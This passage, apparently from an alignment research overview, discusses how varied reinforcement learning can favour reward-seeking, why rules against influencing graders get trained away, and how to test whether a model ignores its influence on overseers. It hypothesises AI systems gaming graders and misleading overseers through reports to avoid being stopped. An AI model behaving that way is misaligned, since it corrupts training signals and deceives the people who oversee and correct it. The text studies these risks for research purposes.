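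Researchers have begun to study which kinds of training produce the trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores one possible pressure with a toy model and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose developers spread a fixed number of training episodes evenly over ten environments instead of using one. A trick that works in only one environment earns reward in a tenth of the episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

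A rule against influencing the grader could also apply in every environment, but a model that followed it would get less reward wherever influence increases reward, so reinforcement learning would discourage obeying the rule. Developers would need to arrange training so that influence brings no reward, as MONA does for influence on later steps. The grader's judgement of the present step is the hardest part to protect.

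### Testing for the motive

None of these experiments trained a language model to follow LCDT or a path-specific objective, or checked whether a model already behaved that way. Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to check this. They suggest using it to study dispositions other than reward-seeking, because a model is less likely to recognise a test if it learned the relevant belief in training than if it read that belief in a prompt.

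To test whether a model ignores its influence on its overseer, researchers could teach one copy that overseers' decisions to stop an agent depend heavily on its reports, and teach another that overseers decide without reading them. In the report example, a standard agent would mislead the overseer if it held the first belief and report honestly if it held the second. An agent that ignored its influence would file the same report either way. A model that was simply honest would do the same, so researchers would also need cases in which the agent could gain by influencing the overseer truthfully. They would also have to repeat the test with different beliefs about what graders reward, because a reward-seeking model might ignore its influence only while it believed that graders wanted it to.
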